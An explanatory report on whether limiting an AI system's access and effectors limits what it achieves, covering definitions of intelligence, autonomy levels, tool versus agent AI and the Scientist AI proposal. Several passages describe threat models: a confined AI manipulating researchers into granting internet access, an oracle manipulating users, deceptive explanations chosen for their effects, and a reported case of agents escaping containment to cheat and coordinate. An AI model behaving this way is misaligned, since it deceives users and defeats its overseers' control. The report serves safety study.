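# Intelligence and autonomous action: whether limiting an AI's access and effectors limits what it achieves

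## What intelligence, autonomy, access and effectors are

An AI system can be good at solving problems and still take no action on its own. A chess program that prints its recommended move leaves a person to move the piece. A simple script, by contrast, can run unattended for years. AI safety researchers care about this difference between intelligence and autonomy because the people who build, deploy or regulate a system can usually decide what it may read, what it may output and which of its outputs take effect without someone's consent. If a very capable system achieves little without those permissions, people can keep control of it by withholding them, even if nobody has been able to check its goals. If it achieves a great deal anyway, withholding permissions fails for the systems where control matters most.

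### One model in four arrangements

A technician wants a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, to help with a fault in a company's accounting software. The technician can connect the model to the job in any of four ways, all of which leave its parameters (the numbers set by training) unchanged.

- In the yes-or-no arrangement, the technician types questions and the model returns a single "yes" or "no" to each.
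- In the written-answer arrangement, the model writes text of any length for this one reader.
- In the approval arrangement, the model proposes computer commands, and each command runs only after the technician accepts it.
- In the open arrangement, the model runs commands itself on a machine with internet access, and nobody looks at them beforehand.

Suppose also that the model can reason privately at the same length in all four arrangements, so that the limits apply only to what it outputs. Then it can work out the same things from a given question and set of files in each arrangement. For example, if it can locate the fault in one arrangement, it can also locate it in an arrangement where it can transmit only "yes".

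Almost everything around the model changes from one arrangement to the next. Its channels, the routes by which information enters or leaves, widen from one bit per question to free text to instructions that a machine executes. Its access, meaning the data, tools, networks and computing it can use, also grows. In the open arrangement, for example, it can fetch a manual or read the error message from its last command. Its effectors, the means by which its output changes the world, go from the technician alone to the computer and whatever the computer can reach. A person who follows the model's advice is also an effector, so even the written-answer arrangement has one. Autonomy, the degree to which the model acts without a person directing or approving its steps, stays near zero until the approval arrangement and jumps in the open one. The open arrangement both removes approval and adds the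 internet, so a difference in outcome between it and the approval arrangement would not show which change caused it.

### Intelligence with and without action

Whether the model is equally intelligent in all four arrangements depends on what intelligence is. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define it as the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which covers learning, memory and reasoning. Nothing in that definition requires the knowledge to go anywhere. Their illustration is a person with locked-in syndrome, a paralysis of almost the whole body, who may be very intelligent and yet cannot act on the world at all. (Most people with the condition can in fact still move their eyes or blink, and answer questions that way, which puts them nearer to the yes-or-no arrangement than to nothing.)

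The best-known formal definition runs the other way. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists, looked for what they shared, and arrived at this: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

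Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and the next reward, given the same history. Reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well things are going, and goals are represented only through reward. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in $\mu$. The set $E$ contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

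$K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the weighted sum over all environments. The chess computer Deep Blue scores badly because it plays only chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run. Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal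 Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition unsuited to evaluating real agents directly. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review, treats it as one of several competing definitions.

This measure of intelligence already includes the ability to act. Legg and Hutter accept that something might be intelligent in the abstract without having an objective or using its intelligence to affect anything, but they exclude this case because such intelligence would be "unobservable" and have no practical consequence. Under their formula, an agent with only one possible action must take it every time, whatever it has understood. All such agents collect the same reward in every environment, so a fully paralysed genius gets the same $\Upsilon$ as a stone. Using this definition to argue that intelligence brings the power to act is therefore circular, because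 the definition already assumes that power.

Legg and Hutter's definition assumes very little action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess has no influence on how the coins land. A "yes" or "no" that somebody scores would be enough action. The formula also has no separate term for a supervisor, so a technician who approves commands is mathematically part of the environment $\mu$, as is a filter that discards everything except one bit. On this reading, moving the model from one arrangement to another changes the environment but not $\pi$. The reward the model can collect in its current environment may fall sharply, but $\Upsilon$ stays the same because it is a sum over all environments.

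Legg and Hutter do separate prediction from action when they distinguish passive environments, where the task is to predict what comes next, from active ones, where the agent must interact with its surroundings to succeed. Solomonoff induction is an ideal predictor for passive environments, and the C-Test is a usable test of prediction, made of puzzles such as continuing the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Legg and Hutter consider tests of prediction alone the poorer measure, because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". This is a judgement about what is worth measuring, and they still accept that the spectator's skill exists and can be measured.

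### Capability and affordances

For the practical question, a vocabulary that separates the system from its surroundings is more useful than either definition. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) provides one for people who inspect AI systems. It traces the causes of an AI system's effects backwards. The effects come from the system's behaviours, meaning what it outputs and in what context. The behaviours come from what the system can do, what it tends to do (its propensities) and its available affordances, which are the resources and opportunities in its surroundings for influencing the world. The earlier causes are the algorithms inside the network, the learning that formed them, and the computing power and data used in that learning. Decisions about security, deployment, training and governance shape the whole chain.

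"Affordances" in this sense covers both access and effectors. The term includes internet connections, robot arms, code interpreters and the number of people who use the system. It also includes guardrails, such as a rule that the system must get human permission before it spends money, and scaffolding, the ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and connects it to tools and memory.

Sharkey and colleagues then split capability into three kinds. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it has now. Reachable capabilities include these, plus whatever it could do after using its current affordances to obtain more. A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse but no contextual capabilities. Their example of a reachable capability is GPT-4,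 the leading model at the time, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could succeed by using web access to find a calculator page.

On this account, widening a system's affordances expands the other two kinds of capability but doesn't change its absolute capabilities. The technician's model is "the same" in all four arrangements in the sense that its absolute capabilities are the same. It has the absolute capability to write a complete repair even in the yes-or-no arrangement, where it lacks the contextual capability to do so. From here on, "capability" without a qualifier means absolute capability.

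Reachable capability depends on absolute capability as well as on affordances. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only link to the outside is a terminal where researchers type to it. They suggest that a sufficiently capable system might manipulate those researchers into giving it internet access, though they cite no case of this. If they are right, restricting a system's permissions guarantees a limit on what it achieves only while it cannot persuade people to grant it more.

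The other complication is where to draw the system's boundary. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and attached databases as part of the system, so adding a technical manual to the database raises its absolute capabilities. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) count only the core mathematical function as the model, and treat even the code that splits text into units for it as a background condition. Roughly, they say a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Under their definition, the manual is something the model has access to, whereas Sharkey and colleagues would count it as part of what the system can do. Neither choice is wrong, but a claim that some restriction "left capability untouched" can be true under one and false under the other. The four arrangements follow Harding and Sharadin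 in keeping the core model fixed.

### The three components of agency

We can know what a system could do, and by what means, without knowing whether it pursues any goal. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree with three components: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Affordances are the scope of a system's possible actions. Goal-directedness is a disposition to select outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. They describe this disposition as a broken symmetry: with all else equal, a goal-directed system favours one state of its environment over another.

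Their examples show how small the difference can be between a system that is goal-directed and one that is not. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained to match the frequencies in its data is not, but doubling the weight of one class for no reason in the data gives it a preference. A language model trained only to predict human text has no goal in this sense. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the later training that turns it into a helpful assistant, typically supply one. Even without that training, the model can serve a goal if scaffolding writes the goal into the input text at every turn and carries out whatever the model predicts a person with that goal would do.

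We therefore can't tell from the four arrangements whether a model is goal-directed. The model in the yes-or-no arrangement might be a pure predictor, or it might choose between "yes" and "no" based on what the technician will do next. Bengio and colleagues hold that the dangerous forms of losing control require all three components, so removing any one would prevent most of them.

### Levels of autonomy

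An agent's autonomy is different from its powers, though the two are easy to confuse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice the developer makes. For example, a program that runs all day unwatched has high autonomy even if its only power is to call a calculator. It has more autonomy than an agent that can use a browser and a code interpreter but often asks for feedback.

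They demonstrate the point by varying only the user's role. The model can operate a computer through its ordinary screen interface, and its tools are web browsing, code execution and document writing. The user always asks for help understanding what generative AI has done to the American economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
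| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code as the user works | Plans and directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and reads the literature, while the user keeps the data analysis | Edits the plan, takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the research and asks which literature deserves more depth | Comments, pauses the work, asks for changes |
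| 4 | Approver | Does the whole study, and stops for log-ins, access keys and sign-off on the report's format | Accepts, refuses or supplies what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report and works around every obstacle | Reads the logs, switches the agent off |

The demonstration uses imagined scenarios to show that the same agent can be described at five levels. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the five versions would produce equally good reports. Their proposed measure of autonomy also does not fully separate it from capability. An evaluator would run the agent alone, then add human help step by step until it passes some threshold, and assign the level by how much help it needed. A weak agent designed to run unsupervised, at Level 5, would therefore be assigned a lower level.

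The technician's approval arrangement also doesn't fit neatly on the scale. The model does the planning, as at Level 4, but a Level 4 agent interrupts its user only for obstacles and consequential steps, whereas the technician must approve every command. Sharkey and colleagues would classify the same requirement as a guardrail that reduces the model's affordances. Human approval can therefore count as a limit on autonomy or on access, depending on whose terms one uses.

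*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed products, uses Level 2 of Feng's scale in its criteria for what counts as an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a different scale, by Mirsky, with six levels from 0 to 5. The agents in that study sent email, ran system commands and managed files by themselves, but they rank only at Mirsky's Level 2 because they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence and hand it back. The higher levels require that ability, so a low ranking does not mean that an agent can do little damage.

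### Oracles, tools, predictors and agents

Four labels recur in the literature, and they describe different aspects of a system. "Oracle" describes its permissions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The technician's model is an oracle under both the yes-or-no and the written-answer arrangement, however it works internally. "Predictor" describes a system's training. A predictor has learned to estimate what is true or what will happen, and has no outcome to bring about.

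"Tool" is the loosest of the four terms and usually means a system with no goals of its own that a person uses. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the calculator as an example of a narrow oracle that already exists and outperforms people. It also notes Bostrom's point that an oracle could be either a tool of this kind or a rational agent confined to answering questions. The two would look the same to a technician on most days, but they would differ if the technician's next decision could serve the agent's goals.

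Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found no agreed meaning of "agent". OpenAI's definition stresses systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's stresses language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. In the approval arrangement, a model could meet Anthropic's definition but arguably not OpenAI's. In this report, an agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself. A few lines of scaffolding can turn a predictor into an agent, so the label applies to a whole arrangement more often than to a model.

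### The two claims

The first claim is that capability is separable from autonomy, so a system can be highly capable even if a person directs or approves each of its steps, or if it takes no steps at all. Feng and colleagues show that this claim is coherent. It would still be false in practice if high capability could come only from training in which a system acts and pursues goals, or if such training left it with goals that no arrangement could remove.

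The second claim is that restricting a system's access and effectors restricts what it achieves. This is true by definition for contextual capabilities, since a system without the internet can't do anything that requires it. The claim is worth testing for reachable capabilities, where the questions are how much a confined system can still bring about through its remaining channels, including the people who read its answers, and whether that amount stays small as the system becomes more capable.

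## The argument that capability does not require autonomy

People who hold that a system can be highly capable while a person directs or approves everything it does have relied on four premises:

1. Knowing how something could be done is different from being disposed to do it.
2. Very capable systems with little autonomy already exist.
3. Animals combine intelligence with drives because evolution selected them for survival, and nothing selects AI systems in the same way.
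4. People can divide hard work into bounded tasks, and a system needs no lasting goals to carry out a bounded task.

Existing systems can support the conclusion only up to the level of capability they have reached. The argument relies on the premise about bounded tasks to extend the conclusion to systems that outperform large organisations of people, and critics have attacked that premise in the most detail.

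### Knowing how, and being disposed to act

Being able to do something does not imply an inclination to do it, as with a locksmith who knows how to open other people's front doors but doesn't go around opening them. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have both argued in public debate about AI that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Eric Drexler, who wrote about advanced AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and returned to the subject in *The Resource Frame* (2026), develops the argument further. He argues that a system can represent goals and reason about them without being organised around any goal.

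Drexler uses the distinction against a common argument for expecting dangerous AI. Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals would pursue them. Drexler accepts the thesis but notes that it applies only to systems that act on a final goal. A system can explain why more computing power would be useful without trying to get any.

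Drexler also calls intelligence and goals "orthogonal dimensions", citing Bostrom. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. This doesn't imply that high intelligence can exist without any goal, so Drexler needs other support for that claim.

One objection is that hard thinking is itself a kind of acting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research organisation then called the Singularity Institute, made this objection in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), using the Rubik's Cube as an example. A computer can work out exactly where any sequence of turns will lead, but nobody has a perfect way of measuring how far one position is from another. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did it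 by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new software that exploits it, rather than by applying ordinary human planning faster. A system that improved on their result would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

Such a system would have to plan its own reasoning, trying approaches that looked likely to lead to a solution and dropping those that didn't. Choosing steps by their outcomes in this way is goal-directed in the sense Bengio and colleagues use. The objection therefore refutes the idea that a very capable system might have nothing goal-directed inside it, but it leaves open what the goal is about. Choosing the next thought because it leads to a proof is different from choosing an output for its effect on the reader. The two are hardest to distinguish when thinking uses resources. A system that runs programs to think would think better with more computers,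 and acquiring computers is an action in the world.

A second objection comes from biology. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that brains evolved to regulate behaviour, and that prediction is one of the ways they do it. Even a bacterium such as *E. coli* steers towards higher concentrations of useful chemicals. Nervous systems later added better sensing and forecasting on top of older control loops, without replacing them. The parts of the brain that predict are not functionally separate from the parts that move muscles, store memories and process sensory feedback. Rival theories of the brain propose different mechanisms, but in all of them predictions persist only insofar as they improve how the brain regulates action.

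In the intelligence we know best, knowledge and control developed together. Developers of language models separated the two, first training a predictor on text and then adding control with scaffolding. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* names the boundary between predictor and control after Descartes' division of mind and body. Ordinary code outside the model sets the permissions, the format of the memory, and the rules for stopping and retrying. In the technician's approval arrangement, the decision to run a command is also made outside the model. Language models therefore show that prediction and control can be built separately.

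The same paper leaves open whether the separation can last at higher levels of capability, or whether systems whose control functions stay outside the model will hit a ceiling. It gives suggestive evidence for a ceiling. Everything the model needs to know about its situation has to pass through a narrow channel of text, and small changes to that text can alter its behaviour a great deal. A model trained only on records of what people did can also talk fluently about a plan while judging poorly whether it would work. LeCun himself expects a more integrated system. His 2022 position paper holds that robust autonomy will require learned world models that support planning and control. He can believe this and still consistently deny that such systems would want to dominate anyone.

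### Three capable systems with little autonomy

A chess engine analysing a position is much better at chess than any person but has almost no autonomy. Someone gives it a position, and it returns a move and a score, then does nothing more until it is given another. It still plans, by searching through sequences of moves for those that lead to a win. A system can therefore be capable without being autonomous, though it may still pursue a goal, which in the engine's case is confined to the board.

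An argument that looks only at finished systems misses the autonomy they had in training. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) report its developers' view that it improved as they removed human input. Chai and Railton treat agency as "a core element" of how AI systems can become more intelligent, because every action is also an experiment. Its result can differ from what the system predicted, and the difference shows where the system's model of the world is wrong. A finished AlphaZero can still evaluate positions for a human player, so learning by acting doesn't require anyone to let the trained system act.

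AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a cleaner case because it has no opponent to beat and no sequence of moves to choose. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually count such systems as agents, because the systems only predict and categorise. But AlphaFold is limited as evidence because its skill is narrow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, excludes AlphaFold from its definition of superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain. One could reasonably suspect that general skill requires autonomy even if narrow skill doesn't.

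A language model trained only to predict text is the best answer to that suspicion. It has had no practice at acting, yet it can continue a legal argument, a computer program or a medical case history.

Two things weaken the example. First, the text the model learned from is a record of people acting. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* explains that such records concentrate solutions and corrected errors that would take a system much trial and error to rediscover. The model's capability therefore depended on the autonomy of the people who wrote the text. Second, models in this state are no longer the most capable. Genewein and colleagues observe that developers now add large amounts of reinforcement learning (training by reward), longer reasoning, tools and scaffolding, and that merely enlarging a text predictor would not be enough to reach human-level general intelligence.

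Further training can also move control from the scaffolding into the model. When developers reward a system for the results of long series of tool calls, it learns which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from an error. People can still withhold permission for each action, but they will find it harder to describe a leading system as only a predictor.

### What evolution selected for

Drexler thinks our intuitions about intelligence, which come from animals, mislead us. In *The Resource Frame* he contrasts a "creature frame", in which we expect any intelligent system to pursue its own ends and resist limits, with a "resource frame", in which intelligence is a supply of capabilities that people can shape and direct.

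His argument begins with the unit of selection. Evolution tests whole organisms. One that fails to keep itself alive long enough to reproduce passes nothing on, so every mental capacity in animals exists because it helped with survival and reproduction, or came along with something that did. In machine learning, selection applies to other things. Training keeps the parameters that reduce error on a task, and researchers keep the architectures, procedures and data that produce useful systems. None of these steps rewards an individual system for continuing to exist. Drexler lists what is necessary for an organism and merely optional for an AI system:

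| Trait | Organisms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The species ends without it | Developers can build and copy the system |
| Self-modification | Needed for growth, healing and learning | Developers can update the system from outside |
| Continuity | Death ends an organism's contribution | People can start a copy when they need one |
| Acting on the world | Needed to stay alive | The system can persist without acting, or respond without initiating |
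| Goals | All capacities serve fitness | The system can have capabilities without goals of its own |

He argues that AI systems are instead shaped by their usefulness to people, so he compares them with domestic animals. People bred dogs for work and company, and cattle for docility. Many of the traits they chose make an animal less fit for life in the wild.

Drexler accepts that AI systems can develop drives in several ways, such as reinforcement learning through interaction with an environment, designs that keep a goal in place over time, and imitation. A language model learns from people who valued their lives and sought power, and it can reproduce that pattern when something in the text prompts it. He calls agency that arises in these ways "contingent agency" because it comes from choices that developers could have made differently. Even reinforcement learning doesn't install a survival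 drive by itself, since training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

The usefulness that Drexler relies on is also the best reason to expect agents. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what it would mean to gain power over people. He gives three reasons to expect developers to produce them:

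- Planning of this kind is useful for many of the tasks people want done.
- The available training techniques may push in that direction.
- Planning may appear as a by-product of sophistication in a system that nobody meant to be an agent.

Carlsmith and Drexler agree that people will select AI systems for their usefulness, but disagree about which kinds of system this favors. If the most useful system is one that pursues an objective over weeks without supervision, people will select for that, even if AI systems never have to struggle to survive. Carlsmith gives this reason for expecting such systems the most weight. He adds that he would find it "a substantial source of comfort" to learn that they aren't uniquely useful.

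The by-product argument is a more direct objection to the example of the pure predictor. Suppose a model becomes extremely good at predicting text, much of which records people planning. Its internal computation might come to make and execute plans of its own, based on a detailed model of the world, and its designers might be unable to tell. Carlsmith thinks this is more likely when planning is more useful for the task. Drexler would answer that a model can represent a planner without being one, much as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. That shows the by-product isn't inevitable. But neither man has settled the matter, because Drexler's answer gives no way to check whether a particular model has acquired the by-product, and Carlsmith claims only that it could happen in principle.

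Chai and Railton raise a different objection, based on evolution. They argue that agency evolved along with intelligence partly because acting is such a good way to learn, and that early agents that could adjust to the results of their own behaviour became able to solve more problems. If they are right, we have no reason to expect hunger or fear in a machine that faces no pressure to survive, but we still have a reason to let it act while it learns. Drexler's argument works well against organism-like drives but much less well against agency in general.

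### Tool AI and the exchange of 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for bounded systems while explaining why he would not recommend donations to the institute. The institute expected advanced AI to be an agent that maximises some measure of value, and was trying to work out how to give it a safe measure. Karnofsky replied that the institute had neglected a safer kind of system, which he called a tool.

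His example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick anyone into taking it.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed data set. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the best action, its probable results and other actions that would score well. As long as programmers can separate calculating from executing, they can replace the execution step with a summary. *Tools versus agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a system asked to prevent human suffering. One plan it finds is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young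 and immortal. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, whereas a tool would show both plans to somebody who could reject the first.

Karnofsky's tool differs from an oracle in the sense of an agent locked in a box, because on his account it has no motivation that confinement would need to frustrate. He thought practically all existing software could run as a tool. He also thought intelligence probably consists of separable steps in which a system first considers actions and then scores them, though he was not highly confident of that.

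Karnofsky anticipated three objections. People had told him that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting itself, which would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that a tool could take part in a process of improvement that stops after a set number of rounds and yields another tool. The second objection was that a tool would have to go out and gather data. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and report what further data would help, and that people could grant it more freedom as they saw each kind of collection work. The third was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He did not dispute that they might, even if capable tools were possible, and said the remedy would be security measures against launching unsafe agents.

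In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky concentrated on the word "summarises". Karnofsky had sketched a program that works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky argued that this sketch leaves four things unexplained: how the program understands the user's wishes, how it models the world, how it searches when it can't examine every action, and how it explains the result.

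The last of these sounds trivial for a road map. It isn't trivial when Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the full reason is a tree of billions of positions, or when a system claims that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer and no human can check how the protein will fold. Somebody then has to specify what counts as a good explanation, and Yudkowsky thought each obvious specification would go wrong:

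- If the system selects explanations that leave the user with accurate predictions, it might answer a question about the cheapest way to be rid of a disease by forecasting certain death. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the forecast comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.
- If it selects for good outcomes, it might say something false that leads the user to do what it scores as good.
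- If it selects for the user's happiness, it might persuade the user to take drugs.

Yudkowsky didn't claim that any of these failures was certain. He argued that a system which chooses its explanations by their effects on people is already selecting actions, even if those actions are all sentences. Karnofsky's post contains a partial reply, which is that the tool's second step doesn't instruct it to maximise anything, so there is no reason to expect deception. This is correct for Google Maps, where a fixed routine draws the winning route, but it is less convincing when results are too complex for a fixed routine to display. Today's chatbots compose their own explanations, and developers train them partly on which answers people prefer. Drexler's main worry in 2026 is a similar one, about systems that give people what they appear to want, with catastrophic effects on human judgement.

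Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what software normally does. Karnofsky described programs that make suggestions. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without anyone's approval, and that trading programs place orders in microseconds. We notice the software that needs our input because we have to respond to it. People remove themselves from the process wherever the drawbacks of their advice outweigh its benefits. This is a reason to doubt that AI will take the form of tools by default, but not that it could. Yudkowsky accepted that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, and admitted that he had not managed to say precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

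### Dividing large work into services

Karnofsky's tool answers one question at a time. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extended the idea to everything a superintelligent agent might do. In what he called comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a task of limited scope and duration, and one of the services is developing new services. Translation is his clearest example. A superb translator needs wide knowledge of the world, including politics and human motives, but its job is to turn one text into another, and it is finished when the translation is. Describing it as an agent trying to steer the future explains little about it.

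*The Resource Frame* proposes handling work too large for any one service the way organisations already handle big projects. Some AI systems draft alternative, non-binding plans, others evaluate them from several angles, and people choose among the plans or send them back. Further systems carry out specific tasks within limits on their authority and resources, while others watch the results and report so that people can revise the plan. The people who choose the plans hold the purpose that lasts throughout the project. Drexler places no limit on how intelligent any of the AI systems may be.

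Drexler acknowledges that large projects need some continuity, since accumulated skill and an up-to-date picture of the situation become more valuable as tasks grow. But he argues that knowledge can persist without a persisting agent. Many copies of a system can pool what each has learned in the field, so that every copy improves and no individual copy needs to persist.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, doubt that even a question-answering system can avoid being an agent. Legg and Hutter's formal definition makes intelligence a property of agents, but the group accepts that high-level cognitive capability can in theory be separated from agency. They argue, however, that an oracle that interacts with a lasting world is an agent whose actions are text. It has fewer ways to act and less control over events than other agents, but it could still have reasons to act on the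 world. For example, an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction errors has an incentive to make the future easier to predict and to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

Calling any system that emits text an agent changes little, because a chess engine with that label still does nothing until someone gives it a position. The point about incentives is more serious, and it depends on how people score the answers. A model that learns to predict a fixed archive can't lower its error by influencing anybody, since the archive is already written. But if developers keep updating a system on whatever its users ask next, it could lower its error by changing what they ask. The training process can then connect a short exchange to every later one, even though the user considers it finished. A task is therefore bounded in the relevant sense only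 if its scoring is also bounded.

Another difficulty is that some work leaves no time for a person to decide. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, whose passenger names a destination but cannot specify every manoeuvre. The car also has to avoid accidents in fractions of a second, with nobody to consult. The task is bounded, since it ends at the destination and leaves the car with no further goal, but the car is highly autonomous throughout the journey. Dividing work into bounded tasks can therefore eliminate lasting goals and still leave a system autonomous while it works.

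Drexler thinks the burden of proof falls on those who hold that intelligence brings dangerous autonomy. They must show that this is true of all sufficiently capable systems, while he needs only one design under which such systems stay bounded and steerable. He is right about the logic. But he argues by analogy with human organisations that such a design exists at superhuman levels, and he says himself that the structure would reduce some risks and leave others unaddressed. Even if such a design exists, it might seldom be used. Genewein and colleagues expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents because human feedback is slow and expensive, even though superhuman performance may not strictly require agency.

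### The premises in weakened form

The distinction between knowing and doing still holds for actions on the outside world. A very capable system will probably choose its own lines of thought by where they lead, so the argument can show only that goals about reasoning need not become goals about the world, not that the system would have no goals.

Nobody in the dispute denies that capable systems with little autonomy exist. The premise is well established for narrow systems. It also holds for broad text predictors, whose capability comes from a record of human action and no longer matches that of the best available systems. It is unproven for general systems that exceed human ability.

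The evolutionary premise needs the most narrowing. It removes the main reason to expect an AI system to value its own survival by default, but usefulness, the imitation of human text and the advantages of learning by acting could each still produce a system that pursues goals.

An AI can do a bounded task without lasting goals if people can say what a finished task looks like, judge an answer without rewarding its later effects on them, and decide in the time available. Karnofsky's route planner meets all three conditions. Designing a cancer drug that nobody can check fails the second if developers judge the system by whether its explanation convinces people. Driving in traffic fails the third because people can't decide quickly enough.

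With these limits, the four premises support the conclusion that high capability doesn't require autonomy in use. They give much less reason to expect developers to keep capability and autonomy separate when combining them is cheaper or works better.

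## Predictors designed to have no stake in outcomes

Drexler's argument depends on there being at least one design in which a system becomes very capable without acquiring goals of its own. The most developed candidate is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues described in 2025. The system would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, the same year to build it. In July 2026, LawZero's researchers published a mathematical argument that their proposed training is very unlikely to produce a disguised agent.

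### Whether removing one component is enough

The proposal starts from the claim that removing any one of the three components of agency prevents most losses of control. This is close to true by definition if the component is removed completely. A system that knows nothing can't plan against anyone, a system without effectors can't carry out a plan, and a system without preferences has no reason to make one.

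Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness are hard to remove completely, though, because all three come in degrees. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system with narrow intelligence still carries some risk, since several narrow systems might collude. They also accept that an AI sealed inside one computer keeps some affordances as long as it can interact with its operators. Without that interaction, nobody could use it. Goal-directedness is the only one of the three that developers could, in principle, remove completely and still have a useful system.

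Recent events fit the claim but don't test it. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Those agents had all three components, so we can't learn from their behaviour what they would have done with one missing.

Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals and very few affordances. The argument for few affordances is that a perfectly trained predictor has only one possible answer to each question, the correct probability, so it can't choose an answer for its effects. This limit is weaker than those a technician can impose. In the yes-or-no arrangement, software outside the model discards everything except one bit, regardless of how the model works inside. A predictor is able to output any probability, and it will output only the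 correct one if its training succeeded. The limit on affordances and the absence of goals therefore depend on the same training, and one failure could remove both.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that a goal-directed system needs some lasting state to keep track of what it values, whereas their predictor carries no memory from one question to the next. The lack of memory usefully rules out plans that depend on remembering earlier answers, but it doesn't rule out preferences, because the network's parameters persist between questions and can encode them. For example, a chess engine that stores no earlier positions still chooses moves that help it win.

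### Recording who said what

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) agree with Drexler that a language model can pick up human drives from the text it learns to imitate. They would therefore start by converting each source in the training data into a statement that is definitely true or false, through a process called epistemic contextualization.

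One example used to explain Scientist AI is the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which explains gravity by saying that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. A language model would train on that sentence as it stands, whereas Scientist AI would train on the true statement that the Society made this claim in 2025. Its training data would present only direct measurements, the results of executed programs and proven statements as facts. Nearly everything else would take the form "someone claimed x", with the source, venue and date.

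A predictor trained only on these records would predict only what people say. The design therefore adds a second rule. For each record that somebody claimed x, training must also include "x is true" as a possible explanation of the record. Suppose laboratories in five countries report that a compound lowers blood pressure. If it does, that one fact explains all five reports, so a predictor that gives the fact a high probability explains the data more simply than one that treats each report as a separate event. The claim that the Earth accelerates upward explains very little and conflicts with a great deal, so its probability should end up near zero.

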